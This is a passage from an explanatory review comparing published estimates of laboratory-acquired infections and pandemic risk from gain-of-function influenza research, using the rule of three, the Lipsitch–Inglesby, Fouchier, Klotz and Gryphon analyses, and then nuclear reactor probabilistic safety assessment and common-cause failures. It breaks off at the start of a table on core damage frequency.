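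Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched more systematically in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, and found 94 reports covering 309 infected people, eight of whom died. Garbuglia and colleagues, who describe the 309 as incidents, note that procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3%. Klotz similarly found that human error caused 67% of the NIH incidents and 79% of 749 select-agent incidents. These percentages depend on how human error is defined, and Klotz includes spills, needle pricks and animal bites. They also cover only accidents with an identifiable cause, which excludes many infections.

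The 309 infections amount to about 14 a year worldwide. According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, a survey in Belgium alone found 94 infections between 2007 and 2012, or about 16 a year. Many were common infections, such as *Salmonella*, that would hardly merit a journal article. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review that extends to 2024, found 250 reports covering 712 infected people, including 276 in research laboratories. Three extra years are unlikely to explain more than twice as many cases, so the earlier search probably missed many.

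Like the record of laboratory disasters, these lists mostly contain accidents of middling severity. Williams and colleagues add that accidents are more likely to be identified in open countries and when the worker could hardly have caught the pathogen elsewhere. Smallpox had already disappeared from the rest of the world when it appeared in Birmingham in 1978, so there was an obvious reason to suspect the medical school. But Balbontin and colleagues describe a serious infection in a Canadian laboratory worker that investigators could not trace, because there was also an outbreak in the worker's region. A worker who caught influenza in a laboratory in winter would look like any other patient unless a doctor had the virus analysed. The records therefore probably miss a higher proportion of laboratory-acquired influenza infections than of infections with rarer diseases.

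### Canada's compulsory reports

Canada has the best available denominator for calculating accident rates. Since December 2015, every facility that needs a licence to handle human pathogens has had to report exposures to the national public health agency, even if nobody falls ill. The accident and licence counts therefore cover the same facilities. The agency uses standard forms, checks each report and asks for a follow-up on the cause. Most other national schemes cover only selected pathogens.

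*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024 among 1,052 active licences, or 67.5 per 1,000. The incidents affected 132 people, with one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. The average rate from 2016 to 2023 was 55.5 per 1,000, and the difference could be due to chance. Annual rates have ranged from 37 to 94 per 1,000.

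Tran, Abalos and colleagues counted 1,058 people involved in exposure incidents in the nine years to 2024. Of these, 36 developed a confirmed or suspected infection or had antibodies indicating one, which is about one person in 29. Few other countries could calculate this proportion, because it requires a count of the exposures that caused no infection. The true proportion could be lower if harmless exposures went unreported, or higher if infections went unnoticed.

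However, the scheme covers little high-containment research. Canada sorts microbes into risk groups by the danger they pose, with group 4 the most dangerous. In 2024, 975 of the 1,052 licences were for group 2, which generally calls for BSL-2 containment. Only 71 were for group 3 and two for group 4. The other four were for a separate category of security-sensitive agents. The only confirmed infection that year was with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that many healthy people carry.

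The group 3 cases alone do not give a BSL-3 accident rate either. Group 3 microbes made up 27 of the 75 involved in the 2024 incidents, but many such exposures happen in hospitals and other diagnostic laboratories licensed for less dangerous work, where a technician opens a culture on an ordinary bench without knowing what is in it. Dividing 27 by 71 licences, which gives 38 per 100, would therefore include accidents that happened outside BSL-3 laboratories.

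The number of licences is also a crude measure of activity. One licence may cover a small company or a large hospital, and the agency does not collect the number of staff or the hours they work. Public health laboratories had 262 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, while private companies had averaged about 12 over the previous eight years. Without staff numbers, nobody can tell how much of that gap reflects safety rather than size, type of work or willingness to report. According to El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, facilities also need not report exposures that come directly from patients' blood and other samples. Reporting is otherwise compulsory, but the agency cannot estimate how many facilities fail to do it.

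### When nothing has gone wrong

Some kinds of laboratory work have no known infections. Dividing zero by the number of laboratory-years gives a rate of zero, which is an absurd estimate after only a year or two. Statisticians often use the rule of three instead, which puts the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate at about 3/*n* after *n* laboratory-years without an infection.

The rule comes from working out how high the rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. Suppose that each laboratory-year has the same chance *p* of an infection, independently of the others. The chance of no infections in *n* laboratory-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). Setting this equal to 5% gives

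*np* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were any higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

Klotz counted at least 14 laboratories that were creating or studying strains of bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. If all 14 worked for ten years without an infection, they would accumulate 140 laboratory-years, and the upper bound on their infection rate would be 3/140, or about 2.1% a year. This is about ten times the select-agent rate of 0.2%, so that record could not show that these laboratories were safer than the average one. Lowering the bound to 0.2% would take 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection, or 107 years for each laboratory. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take more than 2,000 years each.

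The true rate may be far below the upper bound. But if infections can go unnoticed, the bound is too low. If laboratories detect only a fraction *d* of their infections, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so it doubles if they miss half.

In 2004 and 2005, a supplier of samples for testing laboratories' diagnostic skills sent out an H2N2 influenza virus, a type that had caused a pandemic in 1957 and no longer circulated. Manheim and Lewis record that it went to 2,750 American laboratories and 3,747 elsewhere, with no infections. Taken at face value, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/6,497, or about 1 infection for every 2,200 laboratories that received it. However, *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* tested only a small number of German workers, finding no signs of infection, and cites no published results from the other laboratories. Without such tests, mild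 infections elsewhere could have passed for ordinary flu. Far fewer workers are known to have escaped infection than the number of laboratories suggests, so the true upper bound is correspondingly higher.

The rule also applies to the chance that an infected worker infects someone else. None of the 11 select-agent infections spread. For 11 cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/11, or 27%, and the exact calculation, which is better for such small numbers, gives 24%. So even if all 11 infections had been with a contagious disease, the record could not rule out a one-in-five chance of spread.

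### Whether a rate carries over

Six workers had brucellosis and four had tularaemia, both bacterial diseases that people mainly catch from animals, and one had a fungal infection. None of these diseases spreads readily between people. The 0.2% rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby apply to pandemic influenza therefore comes from a record with no viral infections.

Klotz argues that accidents with one pathogen are a reasonable guide to accidents with another, because human error causes most of them and people drop things and prick themselves whatever microbe they are handling. The argument is convincing for exposures but less so for infections. Whether a spill infects anyone depends on how the microbe enters the body, how large a dose it takes, and whether the worker is vaccinated. In Klotz's data, four of the 11 NIH incidents involved tuberculosis, which Klotz suggests might be easier to catch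 in a laboratory because it spreads through the air. If so, influenza, which also spreads through the air, could be easier to catch than the select-agent record implies.

Laboratories that work with the most dangerous influenza strains take extra precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby list better containment, vaccination and antiviral drugs among the reasons the infection rate they use may be too high. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam created one of the disputed bird flu strains, contends that the laboratory's design and operating procedures reduce human error. Klotz replies that the institutions reporting accidents to NIH describe similarly thorough training and still have infections. Neither side has an infection rate for these laboratories, and by the rule of three they are unlikely to get one soon.

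Applying one country's accident rate to another is even riskier, because nearly all the usable figures come from North America. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or compulsory training. In the international assessments that Williams and colleagues cite, high-income countries average 70 out of 100 for biosafety and biosecurity, and low-income countries average 32. These scores measure rules and training, and nobody has shown how closely they correspond to accident rates. It is reasonable to expect more accidents where oversight is weaker, but the published record cannot confirm this because countries with weak oversight also report less. Most of the events that Manheim and Lewis list took place in the United States, largely because it does more of this research and its laws let outsiders request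 the records.

Old infection rates are a poor guide to current ones. Manheim and Lewis cite 423 infections in the American biological weapons programme between 1943 and 1969, a period that began before modern safety cabinets and many vaccines were in routine use. The Army's infectious disease institute, which now does defensive research, had no reported illnesses in more than 50,000 entries to its high-containment laboratories in 2010. Even allowing for the different work, safety has almost certainly improved since the 1940s. The trend over the past few decades is much less clear. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* describes a gradual fall in yearly infections since 1965, while Manheim and Lewis, comparing two large reviews that run from 1979 to 2015, consider the direction ambiguous. The number of high-containment laboratories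 has also grown, so yearly infections worldwide could have risen even if every laboratory had become safer.

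## Expected deaths from a year of high-risk laboratory work

Analysts calculate expected deaths by multiplying the infection rate by three more numbers: the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic, the share of the world's population that catches the disease, and the share of those people who die. Nobody can measure any of the three for a virus that has never circulated among people, so published estimates for one laboratory working for one year range from a small fraction of one death to more than a million. Most of these estimates concern experiments on influenza strains that might be able to cause a pandemic.

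### The calculation by Lipsitch and Inglesby

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Two months later Lipsitch and Inglesby published an estimate for laboratories that create virulent, transmissible strains of influenza. They offered it to illustrate what a full risk assessment would do in more detail.

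The estimate uses an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, from US select-agent records. The chance that an infection leads to global spread is taken as 5% to 60%, the range from simple epidemic models. The share of the world's population infected is 24% to 38%, as in past influenza pandemics. The case-fatality ratio ranges from 1%, for a greatly weakened virus, to 60%, roughly the share of recognised human cases of H5N1 bird flu that were fatal. The table shows the expected deaths from multiplying these figures for a population of 7 billion.

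| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads globally | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year** | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of the world infected | 24% | 38% |
| Case-fatality ratio | 1% | 60% |
| **Deaths if there is a pandemic** | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

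Lipsitch and Inglesby round their intermediate results. In their published correction, they estimate that a pandemic would kill 20 million to 1.6 billion people, and that the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. The original article gave 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million. The low end was a mistake, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths gives an expected toll of 200, not 2,000. People still quote the original figures, which remain in the copy in Harvard University's repository.

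The NIAID infection rate of about 1% per full-time worker-year gives a higher estimate, roughly 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths a year for each full-time worker.

The upper end of the calculation is a worst case that assumes nothing slows the disease. It may also overstate deaths, because it applies a 60% fatality rate among recognised cases to the 38% of the population assumed to be infected, including people with mild infections. If doctors miss many mild cases of H5N1, the true fatality rate is lower. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider this unsettled but see little evidence that many mild cases have been missed.

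### Why the range is not a confidence interval

The high estimate of expected deaths is more than a thousand times the low estimate. The case-fatality ratio contributes a factor of 60, the chance of global spread a factor of 12, and the share infected only 1.6. The range comes from multiplying the low ends of the inputs together and the high ends together, so it isn't a 95% confidence interval.

If each of the three ranges were a 95% interval, there would be a 2.5% chance that the true value lies below it. If the three quantities were also independent, the chance that all of them lie below their ranges would be 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000. Usually a low value for one would partly offset a high value for another. If the logarithm of each quantity also followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for expected deaths would run from about 5,000 to 630,000, a factor of about 120 instead of 1,140.

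The quantities are probably not independent, though. A more transmissible virus is more likely to escape control and likely to infect more people if it does. A more severe virus might be less likely to escape control, since doctors notice a cluster of dying patients sooner than a cluster of coughing ones.

The published ranges are not 95% intervals either. The 5% to 60% range collects results from different models, and the 1% to 60% range runs from a guess about a weakened virus to a worst case. The infection rate has no range, although the accident records are compatible with anything from 0.04% to 5% a year. As a confidence interval, 2,000 to 1.6 million is therefore too wide because it combines the extremes of both ranges, but also too narrow because it omits the uncertainty in the infection rate. It is safer to treat the two ends as scenarios.

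An expected value is a single number, so someone who is unsure about the inputs should average over the possibilities. Under the bell-curve assumption, the average is about 120,000 deaths per laboratory-year. This is about twice the middle value of 57,000 because the worst combinations of inputs contribute most of the deaths.

### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015) that the estimate ignored the precautions at laboratories like his own in Rotterdam, and he recalculated it for that laboratory.

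Fouchier begins with the same select-agent records. None of the infections in them was viral, so he puts the rate for virus research below 1 in 70,000 worker-years. Staff in Rotterdam work through gloves built into airtight cabinets, and they work in pairs when handling animals. Fouchier assumes that these and other measures make an infection at least ten times less likely, though he acknowledges that nobody knows the exact figure. Vaccination prevents about 65% of the remaining infections, and prompt treatment with antiviral drugs prevents 80% of the rest. For the ten people with access to the laboratory, he calculates less than one infection in a million years.

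He then reduces the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on. A vaccinated and treated worker should shed a hundredth as much virus. Quarantine would leave the worker with at most one contact, a partner at home, instead of about a hundred. A virus adapted to ferrets should spread at most half as well between people. These adjustments lower the estimate from 5–60% to 0.00025–0.003%.

Multiplying the two halves gives less than one onward transmission in 33 billion years, even with the higher of the two percentages. Fouchier calls this risk negligible and notes that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. Although he describes the outcome as onward transmission, he uses the same 5–60% range that Lipsitch and Inglesby use for global spread, so the two results are comparable. Their high-end probability is 0.12% a year, about 40 million times Fouchier's. The table shows where the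 difference comes from.

| Change to the calculation | Divides the yearly probability by |
|---|---|
| Counting fewer than one viral infection instead of four infections, and ten workers instead of an average registered laboratory | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
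| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well between people than between ferrets | 2 |
| **All of these together** | **about 40 million** |

The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, together lower Fouchier's probability by a factor of 100,000. Without them, it would be roughly 1 in 330,000 a year, about 400 times lower than the one he was criticising.

Fouchier also rejects the assumed death toll. He argues that mild cases of H5N1 often go unrecorded and that ferrets infected with the altered virus through the air did not die. He gives no estimate of his own. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, a yearly probability of 1 in 33 billion would mean only 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

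### The rejoinder

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, published in the same journal, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) agree that a risk assessment should give credit for extra precautions, but they object to how Fouchier chose the amount. They call the factors of 10 for better containment and 100 for quarantine arbitrary, and argue that using large round numbers for unknown effects is the opposite of caution when the possible loss is so great. Some clinical evidence does exist on how much virus a treated worker sheds. It suggests a five- to eightfold reduction, even if the drug and the vaccine both work against the altered strain.

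They also accuse Fouchier of counting some protections twice. Many people who work with select agents are already vaccinated, and they receive prompt treatment after a suspected exposure. The infections behind the 0.2% rate therefore largely occurred despite these protections, and Fouchier subtracts their benefit again. This criticism is fair for the drug adjustment but weaker for vaccination, because six of the 11 recorded infections were brucellosis, for which no human vaccine is in general use.

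Accidents can also happen outside the laboratory that took the precautions. In 2014 the CDC disclosed three incidents in which staff had moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was safe. One involved anthrax bacteria and another Ebola virus, both of which staff thought were inactivated. The third involved an influenza sample that nobody knew was contaminated with a dangerous bird flu. Fouchier's cabinets, vaccinations and quarantine rules would do little to protect workers in another building who don't know what they have received.

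Even within the Rotterdam laboratory, drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure, but Fouchier multiplies the protections as if each worked independently of the others. If one infection in 20 went unnoticed, and those workers took no drugs, went home as usual and shed a normal amount of virus, his other figures would give a probability of global spread of about 1 in 13 million a year, 2,500 times his estimate. Greater confidence in the quarantine rules would not lower this figure, because workers with unnoticed infections are never quarantined. In the NIH accident reports, most infected workers did not know how they had caught the disease.

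The upper bound of 1 in 70,000 is also a statistical error, though a smaller one. By the rule of three, no viral infections in 70,000 worker-years supports an upper bound of 3 in 70,000. Those worker-years also include the time of people who study only bacteria.

Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that only six ferrets caught the altered virus through the air. None died, but with so few animals, the true death rate in ferrets could still be as high as 46%. They accept that some strains made this way may be harmless to people. If three in four were, the expected death toll would fall by three-quarters, which they regard as a modest reduction in a very large number.

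Fouchier's figures, which he calls conservative, imply one infection per 700,000 worker-years even before he allows for vaccines and drugs. Lipsitch and Inglesby say this is far lower than current estimates for any category of laboratory. Their reply is convincing on the main point. Fouchier's laboratory is probably safer than average, and he may even be right about the factor of 10, but a probability of 1 in 33 billion depends on every protection working whenever it is needed.

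### After one worker is infected

The two sides' estimates differ by a factor of 2,000 for how often workers become infected, and by a factor of 20,000 for what happens after an infection. Computer simulations can partly inform the second estimate, because they can follow an infection from person to person under different assumptions about detection.

Merler and colleagues simulated a laboratory escape in Rotterdam, the city where Fouchier works. Their success in containing viruses with a reproduction number below 1.5 supports his view that quarantine and contact tracing can work very well. But most of the outbreaks they failed to contain at those reproduction numbers occurred because nobody detected the escape, which supports the reply to him.

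Merler and colleagues assumed a three-day delay between the first warning and the response, followed by the closure of 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. For viruses with a reproduction number above 1.5, containment was feasible only if the delay was no longer than three to five days and health workers found more than 60% of infected close contacts. Rotterdam was probably the most favourable city for containment among those they examined. The same measures failed several times as often in Paris at low reproduction numbers. They left vaccines and antiviral drugs out of the simulation, partly because they doubted that an effective vaccine would exist for a modified virus.

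In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether laboratories could find infections sooner. They simulated a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, with a reproduction number of about 2, in a network of 20 laboratory workers and 980 other people. Each simulation began with one infected worker and covered 100 days. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 192 combinations of test frequency, test sensitivity and how long infected people waited before isolating.

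Without routine testing, 42% of the infections led to an outbreak of 50 or more people. Testing every worker once a week cut this to 20% with an 80% sensitive test and a one-day delay before isolation, and to 30% with a 50% sensitive test and a two-day delay. Testing five times a week reduced it further, to between 12% and 19%. Frequency mattered more than sensitivity, and a laboratory can test more often without waiting for a better test.

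An outbreak of 50 people is far smaller than a pandemic. About a third of the model's outbreaks that reached this size were still growing after 100 days, but in a network of only 1,000 people, an epidemic can also slow because it runs short of people to infect. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how much testing might help than how often an infected worker would start a pandemic. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot estimate the absolute benefit of testing, because nobody has established how often laboratory workers become infected.

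The model also sets the false-positive rate to zero. Testing 20 workers weekly takes 1,040 tests a year. If one test in a thousand gave a false positive, the laboratory would have about one false alarm a year, but only one real infection in 500 years at the select-agent rate. Without a reliable second test, staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Klotz's estimates

Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, has published several estimates for all the laboratories doing this work together. A small yearly probability adds up over many laboratories and years. If *p* is the chance of an escape from one laboratory in one year, the chance of at least one escape from *N* laboratories in *Y* years is

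1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *Y*)

Klotz and Sylvester applied this formula in 2014 to ten laboratories working for ten years. With the 0.2% infection rate, the chance of at least one escape is 18%. Their worst case raises the yearly rate to 2.4% and the chance of an escape to 91%. They then assume a 30% chance that an escape becomes a pandemic, which makes the overall chance of a pandemic 27% in the worst case. However, the 2.4% comes from an early government assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas. It concerns foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads among livestock, so it is weak evidence of how often influenza researchers infect themselves.

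In 2019 Klotz, in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, used a longer run of select-agent records and a count of 14 institutions working on the most worrying influenza strains. Klotz judged that ten infections had gone undetected or unreported at first, in 4,067 institution-years. That is a rate of 0.246% a year, and over five years it gives

1 − (1 − 0.00246)^(14 × 5) = 15.8%

Cohen and colleagues cite the 15.8% but give the yearly rate as 0.003, which would produce 19%. The discrepancy comes from rounding, and the 15.8% is correct for Klotz's inputs. Including four doubtful cases raises the result to 21%, and using the NIH accident reports raises it to 68–87%.

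Klotz estimates the chance of a pandemic by multiplying the chance of an escape by 15%, chosen from a range of 5% to 40%. The low end of this range appears to rest on a misreading of the study by Merler and colleagues. Klotz presents the study's 5% to 15% as the chance that an escape causes a pandemic, but it is the chance that nobody detects the escape. The 15% figure is still reasonable because it lies within the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby use. It gives a 2.4% chance of a pandemic over five years, which Klotz reports as 2.5%.

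Klotz assumes that the virus infects 15% of the world's 7.7 billion people and kills 2% of those infected, about the same share as the 1918 influenza. A pandemic would then kill 23 million people, and the expected toll would be 8,700 deaths per laboratory-year. If the virus were no deadlier than ordinary seasonal influenza, with 290,000 deaths, the same chance of a pandemic would give an expected toll of 109, about one-eightieth as many.

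### The Gryphon study

During the funding pause, NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the paused research. Gryphon's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) describes the background to the study. NIH paid $1.1 million for it, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study is the most detailed attempt so far to calculate the steps between an accident and a pandemic.

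*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes three linked models. The first estimates how often various kinds of accidents infect someone, the second whether an infection escapes local control, and the third how many people a global outbreak would harm. Gryphon filled gaps in the published data by interviewing laboratory workers, safety specialists and public health staff.

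Gryphon's results are mainly comparisons. Work with past pandemic influenza strains at BSL-3 was about a tenth as likely to infect someone as work with seasonal influenza at BSL-2, and work with SARS was about 3% as likely. Gryphon also concluded that a modified influenza virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people who caught it. These comparisons do not give an expected number of pandemics.

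Gryphon needed an absolute infection rate to estimate how often laboratory accidents would cause a pandemic, but it had almost no data. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, quotes the relevant passages from the December 2015 version. The researchers knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but suspected that some might have gone unreported. They calculated that if there had been three, accidents across all 100 laboratories would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. For a single laboratory, that would be once every 75,000 to 500,000 years.

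These long intervals depend on a low estimate of the chance that a laboratory infection leads to a pandemic. For seasonal influenza, Gryphon put the chance that an infected worker starts a local outbreak at about 2%, and the chance that a local outbreak becomes a pandemic at about 20%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.4% that an infection leads to a pandemic, compared with 5% to 60% in the calculation by Lipsitch and Inglesby.

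Klotz argues that the 2% step is unnecessary, because one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, and that removing it would raise the risk 50-fold. But the step also seems to account for health surveillance and isolation. Casagrande explains that these make an infected laboratory worker much less likely to start an outbreak than a member of the public infected without knowing it. Removing the step would therefore ignore the benefit of those protections. However, the 2% is for seasonal influenza, to which many people have some immunity, so it could be too low for a new strain.

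Klotz's commentary also uses Gryphon's figures to estimate expected deaths from work with altered bird flu. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% a year, which Klotz multiplies by 3%, assuming that staff take the same precautions as in a SARS laboratory. Multiplying the result by 0.4% gives a yearly chance of a pandemic of about 1 in 5.6 million. If the pandemic killed 90 million people, the expected toll would be 16 deaths per laboratory-year. Using Gryphon's 10% ratio for pandemic influenza instead of 3% would raise this to about 55, and applying Klotz's 50-fold correction to the original estimate would raise it to 820.

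*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) summarises Gryphon's results differently. It gives a yearly probability of 0.002% to 0.1% that accidents in this research in the United States cause a pandemic, and 4 million to 80 million deaths from a laboratory-started outbreak of natural influenza strains. The upper probability, one pandemic in 1,000 years, is close to the figure of one in 750, but the lower, one in 50,000, is a tenth of the figure of one in 5,000, probably because it assumes fewer unreported infections.

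The next table converts the estimates to expected deaths so that they can be compared. The figures for Gryphon combine its interval of 750 to 5,000 years with the death tolls in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's summary, and those for Fouchier assume the highest death toll in the debate.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of a pandemic from one laboratory | Deaths in the pandemic | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
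|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, corrected | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 20 million to 1.6 billion | 2,000 to 1.6 million |
| Klotz, 2019 | 1 in 2,700 | 290,000 to 23 million | 109 to 8,700 |
| Gryphon Scientific, with three unreported infections | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 75,000 | 4 million to 80 million | 8 to 1,100 |
| Klotz, 2015, from Gryphon's figures | 1 in 5.6 million | 90 million | 16 |
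| Fouchier | Less than 1 in 33 billion | 1.6 billion | Less than 0.05 |

Fouchier's estimate is by far the furthest from the others, and the objections to it are the most serious. The remaining estimates still differ by a factor of about 200,000. Much of the gap between Gryphon's estimate and that of Lipsitch and Inglesby comes from different estimates of the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. Better data on how quickly laboratories notice infections could narrow that gap, but could not establish how deadly an unknown virus would be.

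### A few laboratories among thousands

All these figures describe laboratories that work with influenza strains that can, or may be able to, cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby call the creation of such strains a tiny portion of infectious disease research. When the funding pause began, NIH identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Klotz and Sylvester wanted a temporary ban on the bird flu work but thought that most research on pathogens should continue without extra regulation.

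The estimates don't fit most high-containment laboratories, which handle organisms that already circulate, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or that spread poorly between people. Applying them to all 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in one worldwide survey would give an implausibly high rate of laboratory pandemics. If each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of causing a pandemic each year, we would expect between one every three years and four every year.

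For the 14 institutions that Klotz counted, the same probabilities add up to between 0.14% and 1.7% a year. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the past century, or roughly 3% a year, and argues that nature is therefore a much greater danger. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, though, these institutions would raise the natural rate by between a twentieth and a half. With Klotz's estimate of 0.5% a year, the increase would be about a sixth, and with Gryphon's, less than a hundredth.

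Outsiders have little way of knowing which of these estimates officials find credible. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) recommended that the US health department publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such work.

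## Probability from engineering models, and the chance that the model is wrong

Fouchier calculated a figure of one onward transmission in 33 billion years by multiplying together the effects of successive protections. Nuclear engineers have calculated accident probabilities in much the same way since the 1970s, because nobody can wait thousands of years to see how often a reactor's core melts. Their method, called probabilistic safety assessment (or probabilistic risk assessment in the United States), calculates the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people. Reactors have now run long enough to give some idea of how far to trust the results.

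### Two pumps

Most assessments use fault trees. An engineer starts with an event that the plant must avoid, such as the loss of all cooling, and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures would cause the event, its probability is roughly the sum of their probabilities. If the event requires all of them, its probability is the product, as long as the failures are independent.

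Suppose that a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years, and that either of two backup pumps can then cool the fuel alone. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. With 0.1 losses of cooling a year, the core overheats once in 100,000 reactor-years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps at once, such as a technician who services them both in the same wrong way. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each pump fails for reasons of its own with a probability of 0.009. The chance of losing both becomes

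0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

or about 1 in 925. The core now overheats once in roughly 9,000 reactor-years, eleven times as often, although each pump is exactly as reliable as before. Buying a third pump would hardly help. If all failures were independent, it would cut the chance of losing every pump to one in a million, but with the shared cause the chance stays at about 1 in 1,000.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses two wrongly maintained pumps as the standard example. Something similar happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure.

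Whole reactors can fail together too. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports an analysis by NRC staff of an American site with two nearly identical reactors. Each reactor has a 1 in 8,000 chance of core damage a year. If the two were independent, both would suffer core damage in the same year about once in 64 million years. The staff estimate that this would happen once in 77,000 years, about 800 times as often. Earthquakes account for just over half of that figure, and loss of the water supply that cools essential equipment accounts for another quarter. Common-cause failures are too rare to supply good data, so the staff used deliberately high generic values. The true frequency may be lower, but it is very unlikely to be as low as once in 64 million years.

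### The Reactor Safety Study

The first official estimates of reactor accident probability were little more than guesses. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely a catastrophic reactor accident was and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the commission as admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

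In the mid-1960s the commission hired a contractor to calculate the probability of a catastrophe at a reactor. Its estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. Bartel calls these numbers "impossibly optimistic". The commission thought so too, and attributed much of the error to common-cause failures.

A much larger study began in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 50 people worked on it for three years, using fault trees, which the aerospace industry had developed. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Commercial reactors of this kind had then operated for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, according to a passage reprinted in *All About Meltdowns* by CCNR, a Canadian anti-nuclear group. By the rule of three, that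 record could rule out only rates above 1.5% a year, 300 times the study's figure, so almost all of the reassurance came from the model.

Critics attacked the study, and the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee admired the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

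Two months later, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the agency's historian, explains how the accident restored the method's credibility. Safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, whereas Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident. But the team's fault trees did not include operators switching off pumps they needed because they misread an instrument. Bartel, however, quotes Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis committee, as saying 40 years on that Rasmussen's study missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

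### Core damage in theory and in practice

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) describes three levels of nuclear safety assessment. The first estimates how often the reactor core is damaged, the second how often a large amount of radioactive material then escapes, and the third what harm the release does. Regulators in most countries require the first two, but full studies of the third are rare. For ordinary water-cooled reactors, typical estimates of core damage frequency run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and a large early release is usually about ten times less likely.

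By about 2012 the world's reactors had operated for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Sornette and colleagues count three core-damage accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if the three damaged Fukushima reactors are counted separately. The number of accidents has not changed since, but operating experience had reached about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024 (IAEA, 2025). The German safety organisation GRS counts 415 reactors now in operation, each adding one reactor-year per year, so the total is now about 21,000. The table compares this record with the calculations, including those for the AP1000, a recent American design, in *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026).

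| Source of the figure | What it covers | Core damage per reactor-year |
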